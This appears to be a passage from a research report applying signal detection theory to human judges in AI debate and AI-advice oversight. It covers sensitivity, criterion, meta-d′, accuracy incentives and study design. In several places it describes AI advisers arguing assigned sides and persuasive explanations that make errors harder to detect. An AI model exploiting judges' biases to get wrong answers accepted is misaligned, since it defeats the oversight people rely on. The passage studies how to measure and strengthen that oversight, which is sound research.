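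| GPT-4o, arguing an assigned side | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Skilled human, arguing an assigned side | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4, arguing an assigned side | 1.8 | −0.2 |

Judges of the first two advisers had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones and leaned toward accepting them. Warning the judges to be more suspicious would change only their criterion, so they would reject more right answers along with the wrong ones. They would need better evidence or more knowledge to raise d′.

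A single error probability cannot separate these two problems. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that two designs for AI-assisted decisions can produce the same accuracy while shifting people's threshold for accepting evidence in different ways. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to AI overseers, contrasts a convincing explanation that makes errors harder to see with one that merely makes the overseer more suspicious. The distinction also clarifies earlier results, in which time pressure seems to have lowered the sensitivity of people judging headlines, and the rarity of mismatched faces seems to have shifted the criterion of people checking photographs.

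The theory also shows why overall accuracy is a poor target for oversight. According to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people who receive advice from an AI more accurate than themselves do better by accepting more of it. For a judge with a d′ of 0.6 and an AI that is right 75% of the time, the most accurate criterion is a c of about 1.8. At that criterion, the judge is right 75.3% of the time, barely more often than the AI, and rejects only 6% of the AI's wrong answers. A company that rewarded judges for accuracy would therefore encourage them to let most errors through. If an unnoticed error does far more harm than a false alarm, the company should want a lower criterion even though accuracy will fall.

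One proposal is to apply the theory to each claim in a debate as well as to the final verdict. Judges would rate how true each claim seemed and how confident they were, then choose a winner. Researchers could calculate d′ for the claims and also meta-d′, which measures how well a judge's confidence separates right judgments from wrong ones. A judge with a high d′ and a low meta-d′ can often spot a false claim, but their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

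The proposal has a good basis, since judges' confidence helps predict their accuracy. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges who had read a debate were right 61% of the time overall, and 74% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. Rating claims separately would also show where in a debate a judge went wrong. But claims in the same debate depend on each other, so ten ratings from one debate contain less information than ten from separate debates. Rating every claim might make judges read more carefully than they normally would.

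Estimates for individual judges need a lot of data. If a judge with a d′ of 0.6 and a c of 0.6 evaluated 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, the 95% range for d′ would be about 0.1 to 1.1. The calculation also requires questions with known answers. A capable opponent can lower d′ just as it can raise an error rate, so developers would have to repeat the measurements for new models.

The proposal includes a third AI, trained on data from psychology experiments, that would warn judges about claims likely to exploit a bias. Nobody has shown that such a model can recognize manipulation in a long argument. A false warning could turn a judge against the honest side, so an experiment would have to count warnings on true claims as well as misleading ones.

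PSFs could help explain why a judge's sensitivity is low, which signal detection theory does not do. Researchers could randomly vary the time limit, the screen or the number of rounds and measure the effect of each on d′ and c separately. For example, requiring an extra round before a verdict should raise d′ if judges have been missing rebuttals. If it changes only c, the extra round is making judges more or less suspicious without helping them see which side is right.
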